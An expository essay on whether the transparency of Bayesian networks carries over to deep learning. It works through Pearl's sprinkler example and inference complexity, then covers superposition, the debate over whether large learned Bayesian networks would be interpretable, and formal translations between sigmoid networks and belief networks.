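# How Far the Transparency of Bayesian Networks Carries Over to Deep Learning

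## Bayesian networks, deep networks and what transfer could mean

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are random variables, each with a probability distribution given its parents (the nodes with arrows pointing to it). Doctors, engineers and geneticists have used such networks to reason from uncertain evidence, such as from a patient's symptoms to a disease. A deep neural network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, that a training procedure sets from examples. The language models behind today's chatbots are deep neural networks.

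Someone who inspects a small Bayesian network can usually see what it assumes and work out why it gives a particular answer. This is much harder with a deep network, which consists of arrays of unlabelled numbers. AI researchers have therefore repeatedly proposed carrying some of the transparency of Bayesian networks over to deep networks, or building AI from Bayesian networks instead. Whether these proposals are promising depends on what that transparency consists of. It includes several properties, and a model can have some of them without the others.

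### Pearl's pavement

The geneticist Sewall Wright was drawing directed graphs of causes in 1921. Modern Bayesian networks owe most to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1982 published a method for updating probabilities on tree-shaped graphs. Pearl was thinking of how readers combine their expectations about a sentence with the evidence of the letters on the page. Builders of expert systems adopted the method, and *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014) lists later uses in medical diagnosis, speech recognition, genetics and error-correcting codes.

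Pearl's standard illustration has five variables. The season (X1) affects whether rain falls (X2) and whether a sprinkler is on (X3). Rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet (X4), and wetness affects whether it is slippery (X5). The absence of an arrow from season to slipperiness represents a substantive assumption that the season affects slipperiness only through the wetness of the pavement. Anyone who thinks the pavement might freeze can object to this assumption and add the arrow.

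The graph fixes how the probability of a complete state of affairs breaks into pieces. In general,

P(x1, ..., xn) = ∏ P(xi | parents of Xi)

and for the pavement,

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet).

Suppose all five variables are binary, with the season either dry or rainy. The network then needs one number for the season, two each for rain and sprinkler (one per season), four for wetness (one per combination of rain and sprinkler) and two for slipperiness, or 11 in total. A full table of all 32 combinations needs 31, because its entries must add up to one. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. In lecture slides, Fisher (2019) gives an example with 30 binary variables that have at most five parents each, where the network needs at most 960 numbers and the full table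 needs more than a billion.

A reader can also read independence claims directly from the graph. Rain and sprinkler are related because both depend on the season, but they are independent once the season is known. If we then learn that someone slipped, they become dependent again, because slipping is evidence that the ground is wet, and either rain or the sprinkler could have wet it. Pearl gives a general test for independence, called d-separation. Observing the middle variable of a chain or a common cause blocks the path through it, while observing a common effect, or anything downstream of it, opens the path through that effect. A computer can run the test in time proportional to the number of arrows, without using the probabilities.

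### Three variables, worked through

A simplified example leaves out the season and slipperiness and treats rain and sprinkler as independent, with P(rain) = 0.2 and P(sprinkler) = 0.3. The pavement gets wet with probability 0.99 if both occur, 0.9 with rain only, 0.8 with the sprinkler only, and 0 with neither.

| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability of this pair | Probability of wet, given the pair | Product |
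|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.0594 |
| yes | no | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.1260 |
| no | yes | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.1920 |
| no | no | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.3774, the overall probability of a wet pavement. When someone sees that the pavement is wet, the probability of rain rises from 0.2 to about 0.49, because the rows with rain account for 0.1854 of the 0.3774. This is the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. If the observer then learns that the sprinkler was on, only the first and third rows still apply, and the probability of rain falls to 0.0594 / 0.2514, or about 0.24. The sprinkler already accounts for the water, so the wet pavement is now only weak evidence of rain. Statisticians call this explaining away. Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, thought it especially hard to reproduce "in any natural way" in rule-based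 systems and neural networks.

Suppose instead that a neighbour hoses down the pavement regardless of the weather. The wet pavement is then no longer evidence of rain. Pearl writes this intervention as do(wet). An intervention sets a variable from outside the network, which removes the arrows into that variable. With the two arrows into "wet" removed, the probability of rain stays at 0.2.

The same surgery works in the five-variable network. Turning the sprinkler on by hand deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler, and what remains is

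P(season, rain, wet, slippery | do(sprinkler = on)) = P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler = on) · P(slippery | wet).

Someone who sees the sprinkler running should conclude that the season is probably dry and that rain is unlikely, but someone who turned it on should not infer either from the fact that it is running. The formula gives the right answers only if the arrows follow real causes, and the probabilities alone do not guarantee that. Pearl and Russell point out that an arrow from fire to smoke and an arrow from smoke to fire can represent exactly the same joint distribution. With the second arrow, however, the formula would wrongly imply that clearing the smoke could put out the fire.

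### Getting the answers out

The table above has four rows, but with thirty possible causes it would have a billion, so practical use requires a method that avoids the table. Belief propagation, the algorithm that grew out of Pearl's 1982 method, avoids it by passing messages between neighbouring nodes. In the wet pavement example, the message from the wetness node to the rain node consists of two numbers, the probability of the observed wetness if it rained and the probability if it did not. Averaged over the sprinkler's two states, these are 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.927 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Multiplying them by the prior probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.1854 and 0.192, and rescaling these to sum to one gives 0.49 for rain, as before. In a larger graph, every node combines the messages from its parents and children in this way and passes on the result.

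On a tree the procedure is exact, and it finishes in a number of rounds equal to the longest path across the graph. Pearl's full pavement network is not a tree, because season, rain, wetness and sprinkler form a loop if we ignore the direction of the arrows. Evidence passed around a loop can return and be counted twice. Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, tested the algorithm on graphs with loops. On two artificial networks and on ALARM, a network that medical experts built for monitoring patients in intensive care, the messages settled after roughly 9 to 15 rounds on average, and the results were close to the exact ones. On QMR-DT, a diagnostic network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, the messages did not settle in any of the four cases tested. The probabilities of nearly all nodes alternated between two values, and averaging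 the two did not help.

The loops alone did not cause the failure. Diseases in QMR-DT are rare, with prior probabilities of around one in a thousand. When Murphy and colleagues replaced these priors with random values between 0 and 1, inference on the same graph gave good results in all four cases.

A popular exact method for graphs with loops merges nodes into clusters until the clusters form a tree, but the computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster. Growth of this kind probably can't be avoided for every network, because Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains why. Any logical formula can be turned into a Bayesian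 network, with coin flips for its true-or-false inputs and probabilities of 0 and 1 for its connectives. Asking whether the output node has any chance of being true is then asking whether the formula has a solution, which was the first problem shown to be NP-complete. A model can therefore be open to inspection even when its consequences are infeasible to compute. Dagum and Luby later showed that even approximating the answers with a guaranteed error is NP-hard in general, though they also found a fast randomised method for networks whose conditional probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

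### Where the readability comes from

Five properties do the work in the pavement example:

- The variables have names that mean something outside the model.
- The graph is sparse, so a reader can consider wetness while thinking only about rain and the sprinkler.
- The probabilities are local. The 0.8 is the chance that the sprinkler alone wets the pavement, and anyone with a sprinkler can check it.
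- A known algorithm leads from these numbers to any posterior, and even its intermediate results, such as the 0.927, have a plain meaning.
- If the arrows are causal, the model also answers questions about interventions.

A model can have some of these properties without the others. Renaming the variables H1 to H5 leaves all the arithmetic unchanged, though people dispute whether the resulting model should still be called transparent. If every variable is connected to every other, the names stay the same but the tables become too large for anyone to read.

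Bayesian networks are one kind of transparent model, meaning a model whose parts and reasoning a person can read directly. Other kinds include decision trees, which are series of questions that end in a verdict; rule lists, which are sequences of if-then statements; and small linear models, which add up a few weighted inputs. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an August 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, adds systems that reason from hand-written logical statements. It also quotes the common complaint among engineers that readable methods tend to predict less well than unreadable ones.

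### Inside a deep network

The basic part of a neural network is a unit, or neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One traditional choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. A layer is a row of such units, and a deep network stacks many layers, using the outputs of each as inputs to the next.

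Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually came next. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight at once, and gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, until the training budget runs out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

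Current language models use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through alternating attention and feed-forward layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) counts 96 of these layers in GPT-3, a model from 2020. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Each attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and copies a weighted mix of information from those tokens. The feed-forward layers process each position separately and contain most of the neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

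Each layer takes a linear reading of the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This makes it a shared channel, since later layers can use what earlier ones added. It also makes the individual entries hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no reason to expect entry 17 to have a meaning of its own, as X4 does in the pavement network, where it means that the pavement is wet.

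Neurons in the feed-forward layers look like better candidates, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Some have clear meanings. Barez and colleagues recount that in the mid-2010s, researchers inspecting an older type of language network by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Most neurons in transformers are harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes one that may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

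The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, three features can fit into two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. A unit that discards negative numbers removes the −0.5 readings. The network can therefore recover all three features from two numbers, as long as they rarely occur together. If two are active at once, each gives a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. At least one of the two coordinates responds to all three features, so studying the coordinates one at a time does not separate the features.

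It remains unclear how far superposition explains polysemantic neurons in real language models. Small networks built to study superposition do exhibit it, so it "definitely occurs in at least some situations", as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, puts it. Barez and colleagues still list it among the field's hypotheses. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), neurons with a single meaning can also sit in the same layer as polysemantic ones, perhaps because the network's most frequent or important features have neurons of their own.

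An engineer with access to a deep network's weights can inspect every one of them, follow every step of the computation, and overwrite any intermediate value to see what happens. The network is therefore open to inspection, but it lacks the named variables, sparse connections and individually meaningful numbers of a Bayesian network.

Pearl also stresses a deeper difference. The arrows in the pavement network represent processes in the world, such as rain wetting pavements, so a reader can see what the model assumes about its subject. The connections in a neural network represent the order of a calculation, and a reader has to work out the model's assumptions from how that calculation runs.

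### What "transfer" can mean

Early work on AI safety used this contrast to recommend transparent methods. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose software approves mortgages. The software never sees an applicant's race, yet it turns down black applicants with the same qualifications as the white applicants it accepts. They write that if the software uses a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. They call software that learns a decision tree or a Bayesian network "much more transparent to programmer inspection", and think an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who have lived in poor areas. MIRI quoted the passage in its 2013 post as part of what it called a common view, and concluded from it that one could invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque ones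 clearer.

That leaves open what would transfer from Bayesian networks to neural networks. There are four separate questions here, and evidence on one often does little to answer the others.

**Is a neural network formally a Bayesian network?** Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, observe that any network of sigmoid units meets the definition, because it is a directed graph without cycles and each unit's output can serve as the probability that a binary variable is on, given its parents. But with several hidden layers, running the neural network gives different probabilities from exact inference in the matching Bayesian network, and proofs of equivalence require a different graph. Even a perfect equivalence could not by itself make a network readable, since it would hold for random weights as much as for trained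 ones.

**Do trained networks carry out Bayesian inference?** To test this, a researcher can generate data from a hidden process with known rules, train a network on it, calculate the correct posterior at each step and look for that posterior among the network's internal values. The rules determine the correct posterior, just as the numbers in the pavement example determine 0.49, so the researcher knows what to look for. A network could pass this test even if no part of it resembles Pearl's graph, or fail it despite having a neat formal translation.

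Interventions are the obvious candidate for a tool that transfers from Bayesian networks to neural ones. Pearl's definition needs only a set of variables and an equation for each, and a neural network has millions of both, so do(X = x) already makes sense there. The difficulty is choosing an X worth asking about. Some computational limits transfer too. A transformer does a limited amount of arithmetic per token, and Cooper's theorem applies to any system doing the computation, so no transformer of practical size can give exact posteriors for every large Bayesian network unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are wrong. If trained networks do some form of Bayesian inference, they must therefore approximate it on hard problems.

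Whether AI can be built from such models is an engineering question. Pearl and Russell saw one obstacle, which is that a plain Bayesian network has a fixed list of propositions, while people reason about new individuals and relations all the time. They suggested that small networks might be assembled when needed from a larger store of knowledge. They also accepted neural networks in place of the probability tables, so a builder can combine the two kinds of model. Whether AI will be built this way also depends on cost, performance and what the companies that train large models want, so a method could work and still get no funding.

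## Whether a large learned Bayesian network would be transparent

Someone wrote the pavement network by hand, using five variables that everyone has words for. A network that could recognise photographs or hold a conversation would need far more variables than anyone could write out, so a program would have to learn most of them from data. People who want to replace deep networks with Bayesian ones often assume that the learned network would be about as readable as the handwritten one.

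The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that a large learned Bayesian network would not be transparent. Wentworth starts from Pearl's pavement example. The arithmetic never uses the word "sprinkler", so replacing all the labels with random strings changes no posterior. The same graph could describe someone's sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, both of these affecting sleep quality, and sleep quality affecting the next day's productivity.

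Researchers who try to interpret a neural network typically want to find something like a neuron that responds reliably to trees, because they would then know what the neuron stands for. The matching task for a Bayesian network is to work out what each node stands for without looking at its label. Wentworth thinks this is basically the same problem, and that nobody can solve it for either kind of model. Labeling a node "tree" does not help, because someone still has to check that the node tracks trees.

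An invented example shows how little the numbers may determine. Suppose a learning program has daily records of rain and sprinkler use but not of the season, and fits a network in which one hidden two-state variable, H, affects both rain and sprinkler use. In reality, half of all days fall in the dry season. It rains on 10% of dry-season days and 50% of rainy-season days. The sprinkler runs on 60% of dry-season days and 20% of rainy-season days, independently of the rain within each season. The records will then show both rain and sprinkler use on 8% of days, rain alone on 22%, sprinkler use alone on 32% and neither on 38%.

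The program can match these figures by making H the season. It can also match them by making H a copy of the rain variable. H is then on for 30% of days, it rains on exactly those days, and the sprinkler runs on about 27% of them and 46% of the others. Infinitely many other versions of H would fit too, because the network has five adjustable numbers and the records fix only three. Records of wetness and slipperiness would not narrow the choice, since these depend on the season only through rain and the sprinkler. A programmer who labelled H "season" would therefore be guessing. A third direct effect of the season, such as whether the trees are in leaf, would usually determine the numbers, but someone would still have to work out that H was the season and which of its states was the dry one.

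Complaints about misleading names are much older than deep learning. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), AI researcher Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. He suggested that a programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes it understands anything. Wentworth makes a similar complaint when he describes node labels as "suggestively-named LISP tokens". Many AI researchers of McDermott's time wrote their programs in LISP.

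MIRI also conceded, in a footnote to its 2013 post on transparent methods, that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is not necessarily more transparent than a large neural network. The post asked how transparency changes with scale. MIRI thought 200 logical rules might be clearer than a 200-node Bayesian network, but left open which would be clearer with 100,000 of each, where a user can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of some X. That advantage again depends on named nodes, because the user has to know which node represents X. With 100,000 two-state nodes and five parents for each, the network's probability tables would also hold about 3.2 million numbers.

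### Where the names come from

Some commenters on Wentworth's post thought that removing the labels removes something real. One wrote that variables have names because the data have names, and that the network models a known process with those names but an unknown one without them. Another, Alex Khripin, pointed out that in a traditional system "season" may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. An engineer can test the physical connection between such a variable and what it represents.

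This is a good reply for measured variables. In the example above, rain and the sprinkler keep their meanings whatever the program does, and only H is anonymous. How much the reply helps therefore depends on the data. A network learned from hospital records might consist mostly of columns such as age and blood pressure. One learned from photographs would also have named inputs, but a reader would learn almost nothing from a name like "brightness of pixel 4,012", and everything of interest would be in the hidden variables.

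Another commenter argued that deep learning is opaque because of the learning. A neural network would also be readable if an engineer chose a meaning for every neuron and set the weights by hand to match. On this view, Bayesian networks look clearer mainly because people usually build them by hand. Wentworth replied that a hand-coded model cannot do what deep learning does, so the fair comparison is between two learned systems. He added that large programs written by people have the same problem, because variables come to mean something other than their names suggest, which causes bugs. But he granted that the problem is much more severe in a learned system of the same size. How a model was made may therefore matter more to its transparency than whether it is a Bayesian network.

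Khripin and Wentworth also disagreed about what it means to interpret something. Khripin imagined a handwritten tree detector that looks for green pixels. It is a poor detector, but anyone who reads the code can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter, and Khripin counts this as interpretability. Wentworth does not, because he thinks it is a mistake to read the code as detecting trees. An engineer who has to certify a system needs at least Khripin's kind of understanding, which is possible without Wentworth's. Khripin's kind still depends on some names, since the reader has to know that certain numbers in the code stand for green.

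### Structure without names

Another defence of probabilistic models is that engineers can train each part for a stated job, instead of optimising the whole system end to end for its final performance. For example, engineers could train one component of a self-driving car only to predict where the lane boundaries are. Its output would then have a meaning that anyone could check against the road. If they trained the whole car for good driving instead, that component could come to output whatever signal most helps the later parts. One commenter suggested that this distinction explains most of the optimism about probabilistic models. The commenter also expected a system that spends most of its computation on inference and planning to need a smaller model of the world, with simpler concepts, than an equally capable neural network.

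The commenter also warned that end-to-end training is powerful, so giving it up may greatly reduce performance. Engineers could recover some of the speed by training a fast neural network to imitate the slow inference, but this would bring back some of the old problems. Wentworth accepted that such a system would be more interpretable in degree, but maintained that the central problem stays the same. Engineers can also train neural networks on separate, stated jobs, so the advantage is not specific to Bayesian networks.

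Bayesian networks have a clearer advantage in that their inference algorithm is known. Another commenter argued that researchers would make huge progress if they discovered that a neural network was running a particular Bayesian inference algorithm on an enormous Bayesian network, even if they couldn't read that network, and that anyone who uses a Bayesian network directly has this knowledge from the start. Wentworth called this a "decent argument" and at least partly accepted it. He added that, apart from the inference algorithm, Bayesian networks and neural networks are both circuits with local connections.

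Because the algorithm is known, a reader can tell what kind of quantity each number is. In the worked pavement example, 0.927 is a message to the rain node, and it would still be one if the node were called G0034. It is less certain that this kind of structure would also leave less room for dangerous computations, as the same commenter hoped. A Bayesian network can represent any logical formula, so a large learned one could contain complicated calculations that nobody intended. Where exact inference is infeasible, a user would know which approximation the system runs but not whether its answers are accurate. Belief propagation failed to converge on the much smaller QMR-DT network.

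xuan, who was doing a PhD at MIT on probabilistic programming, drew a distinction in the same discussion between structural interpretability and naming interpretability. (A probabilistic program makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution, which makes it a more general relative of the Bayesian network.) xuan accepted that many methods for learning such models produce uninformative variable names. But in practice the designers usually restrict what the learning procedure can build. One of xuan's examples is a system from 2019 by Saad and colleagues, which describes a series of measurements over time by combining ready-made mathematical parts. Users can analyse the programs it produces to find out whether a series is likely to have a linear trend, a repeating pattern or a sudden change.

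This example passes Wentworth's renaming test better than the pavement does. If someone renames the repeating part G0034, it still repeats, and a mathematician could recognise it from its formula, because its meaning comes from what it does. The method requires designers to know in advance which parts the answer will need, which is realistic for a time series but much less so for a conversation. xuan thought that readability might reduce performance in learning low-level visual patterns, but perhaps not in learning how a piece of furniture is put together.

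### Fewer parameters, and how many is too many

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title too strong. Suppose a task needs N unlabelled parameters in a deep network and M in a probabilistic program. Byrnes finds it plausible that M is much smaller than N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, it may still be easier in some literal sense, but people will understand neither. Byrnes would have preferred a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

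The assumption that M is smaller is open to doubt. One commenter replying to Byrnes predicted that flexible probabilistic programs would usually need about as many parameters as deep networks. The commenter expected them to need far fewer only where people already understand the process well, as in many physics experiments, or where the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn. Nobody in the discussion offered measurements on a task that both kinds of model can do.

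A researcher in program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) objected that Wentworth was speculating while real alternatives existed. The researcher cited Osbert Bastani's work on extracting decision trees from more complex models, and Deep3, a system that learned programs and matched the best character-by-character language models of its day. Someone else doubted that this would scale. They argued that a reader could trace any single decision through the branches of a decision tree that imitated GPT-3, but would have little idea what the tree would do in a new situation without running it. The researcher thought that tracing decisions was already an improvement over neural networks, and that the other complaint applies to any large piece of software.

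People also understand some very large models, in some sense. xuan listed the Unity game engine, which simulates physical scenes, Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics across the world. No single person understands the whole of any of these models, yet xuan considers them far more interpretable than learned neural models. These examples count against a maxim that the writer gwern gave in the same thread, that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful.

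Byrnes agrees that the maxim exaggerates, and proposes instead that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple for artificial general intelligence. He imagines a learned probabilistic model of the whole world that includes the facts that tyres are usually black and that some people think it gauche to wear white after Labor Day, as well as hunches about when to try a particular inequality in a mathematics problem. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated than the existing programs xuan admires. Byrnes doubts that its structure would stay readable, or that anyone could automatically attach English names to the intuitions of a physicist like Ed Witten.

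xuan's examples do show that size alone does not make a model unreadable. But people wrote all three, and they divided the work into pieces that separate teams could understand, name and test. xuan concedes that automating this ability is the difficult part, and that program synthesis is in its infancy there. So Byrnes has the better of the argument about learned models, at least until a learning procedure produces something as large as Unity and as well organised.

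Another commenter distinguished the difficulty of naming a network's parts from the difficulty of understanding a billion of them together. Even if every node in a billion-node Bayesian network had an accurate description a few paragraphs long, there would be too much for readers to take in. The commenter guessed that converting a neural network into such a labelled network would go only one to five thousandths of the way towards making large models safe for critical decisions.

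### What people can do with a clear model

Zachary Lipton had already separated these difficulties in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A person can simulate a model if they can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and step makes sense individually, which Lipton notes rules out models with anonymous features. Whether a person can simulate a model depends mostly on its size, and Lipton concluded that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very deep decision tree. The three-variable pavement network is decomposable, and a person can simulate it. A billion-node network with perfect labels would still be decomposable, but it would be too large to simulate. A person could simulate a three-node network with nodes called G0034, G0035 and G0036, but it would not be decomposable because its variables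 are anonymous.

Experiments suggest that people have difficulty simulating even small models, and that making a model clearer has side effects. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the basic design, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

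Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its sensible predictions more closely than other participants did. The researchers also included unusual apartments on which the model made large errors, such as a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms that it priced far too high. Participants who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting these errors than those who could not. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers overloaded participants and drew their attention away from the odd apartment.

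Wentworth suggested that we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because neural networks at least look as incomprehensible as they are, whereas a label like "sprinkler" makes people think they understand a node. The apartment experiments do not confirm this, because they did not test labels and their participants were online workers with no special training. But they show that making a model easier to read can make people worse at catching its mistakes, even when the model has eight features or fewer.

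### Explanations a computer could find

A reader who cannot hold a large model in mind could ask a computer to summarise the model's reasons. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyses how hard this is for different kinds of model. The paper considers three questions about a single verdict from a model that gives yes-or-no verdicts from yes-or-no inputs, as a simple loan program might.

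| Question about one verdict | Decision tree | One-layer linear model | Multilayer neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee it, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | fast | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |

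"Fast" means that the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The linear model is easy because each input moves the total up or down by a fixed amount. To check whether some inputs guarantee a verdict, a program sets every other input to its least favourable value and computes whether the total still gives that verdict. In a multilayer network the effect of one input depends on the others, so no such shortcut is known, and the number of combinations to check doubles with every additional input. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier to explain.

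The results support the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to explain than neural networks, though the third question is hard even for trees. Where a Bayesian network falls in this ranking depends on the network. The simplest kind of Bayesian classifier has one cause whose effects are independent once the cause is known. If the effects are yes-or-no, each observation adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, so the classifier is a one-layer linear model and all three questions can be answered quickly. For a Bayesian network that encodes an arbitrary logical formula, the second question is as hard as it is for a neural network. If some of the Bayesian network's variables are unobserved, even computing its classification can be infeasible, whereas a neural network computes its classification in one pass through its layers.

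MIRI asked in 2013 whether being a Bayesian network reliably predicts a system's transparency. On this measure it does not, and the shape of the graph matters much more.

### What is left without names and at scale

The five properties that make the pavement network readable hold up very differently.

| Property | If the names go | If the network also becomes very large |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful variables | Hidden variables become anonymous; measured ones keep the meaning of the measurement | Nobody can write or check all the missing names |
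| Sparse graph | Unaffected | Each neighbourhood stays small if the learning procedure limits the number of parents |
| Local probabilities | A reader can see each number but cannot check it against the world unless the variables around it are known | There are millions of numbers to check |
| Known inference algorithm | Unaffected | Exact answers may be infeasible, and approximations can fail |
| Interventions | The arithmetic still works, but a reader may not know what action it describes | Learned arrows may point the wrong way |

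The last property is especially fragile when the network is learned. Determining which way the arrow between fire and smoke should point from observations alone requires further assumptions. A person building the network by hand already knows the direction, but nobody can apply that knowledge to a learned network with anonymous nodes, because nobody knows which node represents fire. Experiments could settle the direction, but someone would first have to know what to manipulate.

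## Formal translations between neural networks and Bayesian networks

Translating a trained neural network into an equivalent Bayesian network would give researchers a known inference algorithm, even if nobody could read the result. Several translations exist, and some are exact, but an exact translation may be no easier to understand than the original network.

### Random units with the same weights

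The most direct translation keeps the graph and the weights of the neural network and makes the units random. Neal (1992), in *Connectionist learning of belief networks*, defined a sigmoid belief network ("belief network" is an older name for a Bayesian network), in which every unit is either on (1) or off (0). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, and the sigmoid of the total gives the probability that the unit is on:

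P(unit i is on | its parents) = σ(bᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ sⱼ), where σ is the sigmoid and sⱼ is 1 if parent j is on and 0 if it is off.

When the total input is zero, an ordinary sigmoid unit passes 0.5 to the next layer, while Neal's unit passes either 0 or 1 with equal probability.

This changes the output probabilities. Suppose that for some input, a hidden unit h is on half the time, and an output unit y has a weight of 6 from h and a bias of −5. When h is on, y's total input is 1, so y is on with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. When h is off, the total is −5 and the probability is about 0.007. The exact probability that y is on is the average, about 0.37. The ordinary network instead uses h's probability as its value, which gives y a total input of 6 × 0.5 − 5 = −2 and an output of σ(−2), or about 0.12.

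In general, the ordinary network replaces the average of a function with the function's value at the average. *A Connection between Feed-Forward Neural Networks and Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Schlesinger, 2017) shows that any feed-forward network approximates a corresponding Bayesian network in this way. The result also covers tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative totals with zero. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the weights. With a weight of 0.6 and a bias of −0.5, the ordinary network in the example gives 0.450, close to the exact probability of 0.451, because the sigmoid is almost straight over such a short range.

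The ordinary network also loses the dependence between outputs. Suppose a second output unit has the same weight and bias as y. In the Bayesian network, both are on at once about 27% of the time, because both usually come on when h does. The ordinary network gives each a probability of 12% and cannot represent the dependence. Treating them as independent gives a 1.4% probability that both are on. Schlesinger expected this to matter in tasks such as marking which pixels of a photograph belong to a horse, where neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label. In tests on horse photographs and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, networks trained as Bayesian networks performed better than ordinary networks of the same design.

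The random version can require far more computation. With 100 hidden units, an exact calculation may have to add up 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. When the inputs are the known variables, Neal points out that one can instead run the network forwards many times with fresh coin flips and count how often y comes on. Reasoning backwards from y to the hidden units is harder. In the small example, if y is observed to be on, the probability that h was on is 0.99. In a large network, Neal estimates such probabilities by Gibbs sampling, which visits the unknown units in turn and redraws each one given the current values of all the others. It is difficult to know how long this must run before the samples are representative. An ordinary forward pass does no backward inference, so h stays at 0.5 whatever y turns out to be.

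Neal wrote that the units of a sigmoid belief network would not necessarily represent propositions "meaningful in human terms", whereas every node in an expert system stands for a proposition that the expert recognises.

### An exact match with infinitely many nodes

Li and colleagues build an infinite tree from the neural network in two steps. This tree is a probabilistic model that a forward pass computes exactly.

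1. Whenever a hidden unit has several children, give each child a separate copy of it, along with separate copies of everything that feeds into it. The copies have the same weights but flip their own coins.
2. Replace every hidden node with L copies, again with separate ancestors, and divide the outgoing weights by L.

In the example above, y then has L parents, each on half the time and each with a weight of 6/L. The total is 6 times the fraction of parents that are on, minus 5.

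| Copies of h | Exact probability that y is on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.12 |

As L grows, the fraction of parents that are on approaches one half, and the probability approaches the ordinary network's value of σ(−2). Li and colleagues prove that the probabilities converge in this way for every unit of a sigmoid network, and that the gradients used in training also match. Each training step with the usual loss therefore moves the weights in the direction that makes the correct answers more probable under the infinite tree. The same step is generally wrong for Neal's network, even though it has the same graph as the network being trained.

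The tree is enormous even for a small L. If a network has three hidden layers of ten units and L is 100, a single output has 1,000 parents, each of those has 1,000 parents, and each of those has another 1,000. The tree for that output therefore has over a billion nodes in place of the network's 30 hidden units.

Li and colleagues do not suggest that anyone build the tree, but they call it "easy to understand" because it has a simple shape and follows a simple recipe from the original network. That is a fair description of the recipe, but the infinitely many copies of a hidden unit are no easier to interpret than the unit itself. The tree also lacks the sparsity that makes the pavement network readable. Although each hidden node has only one child, the number of its parents can grow without limit.

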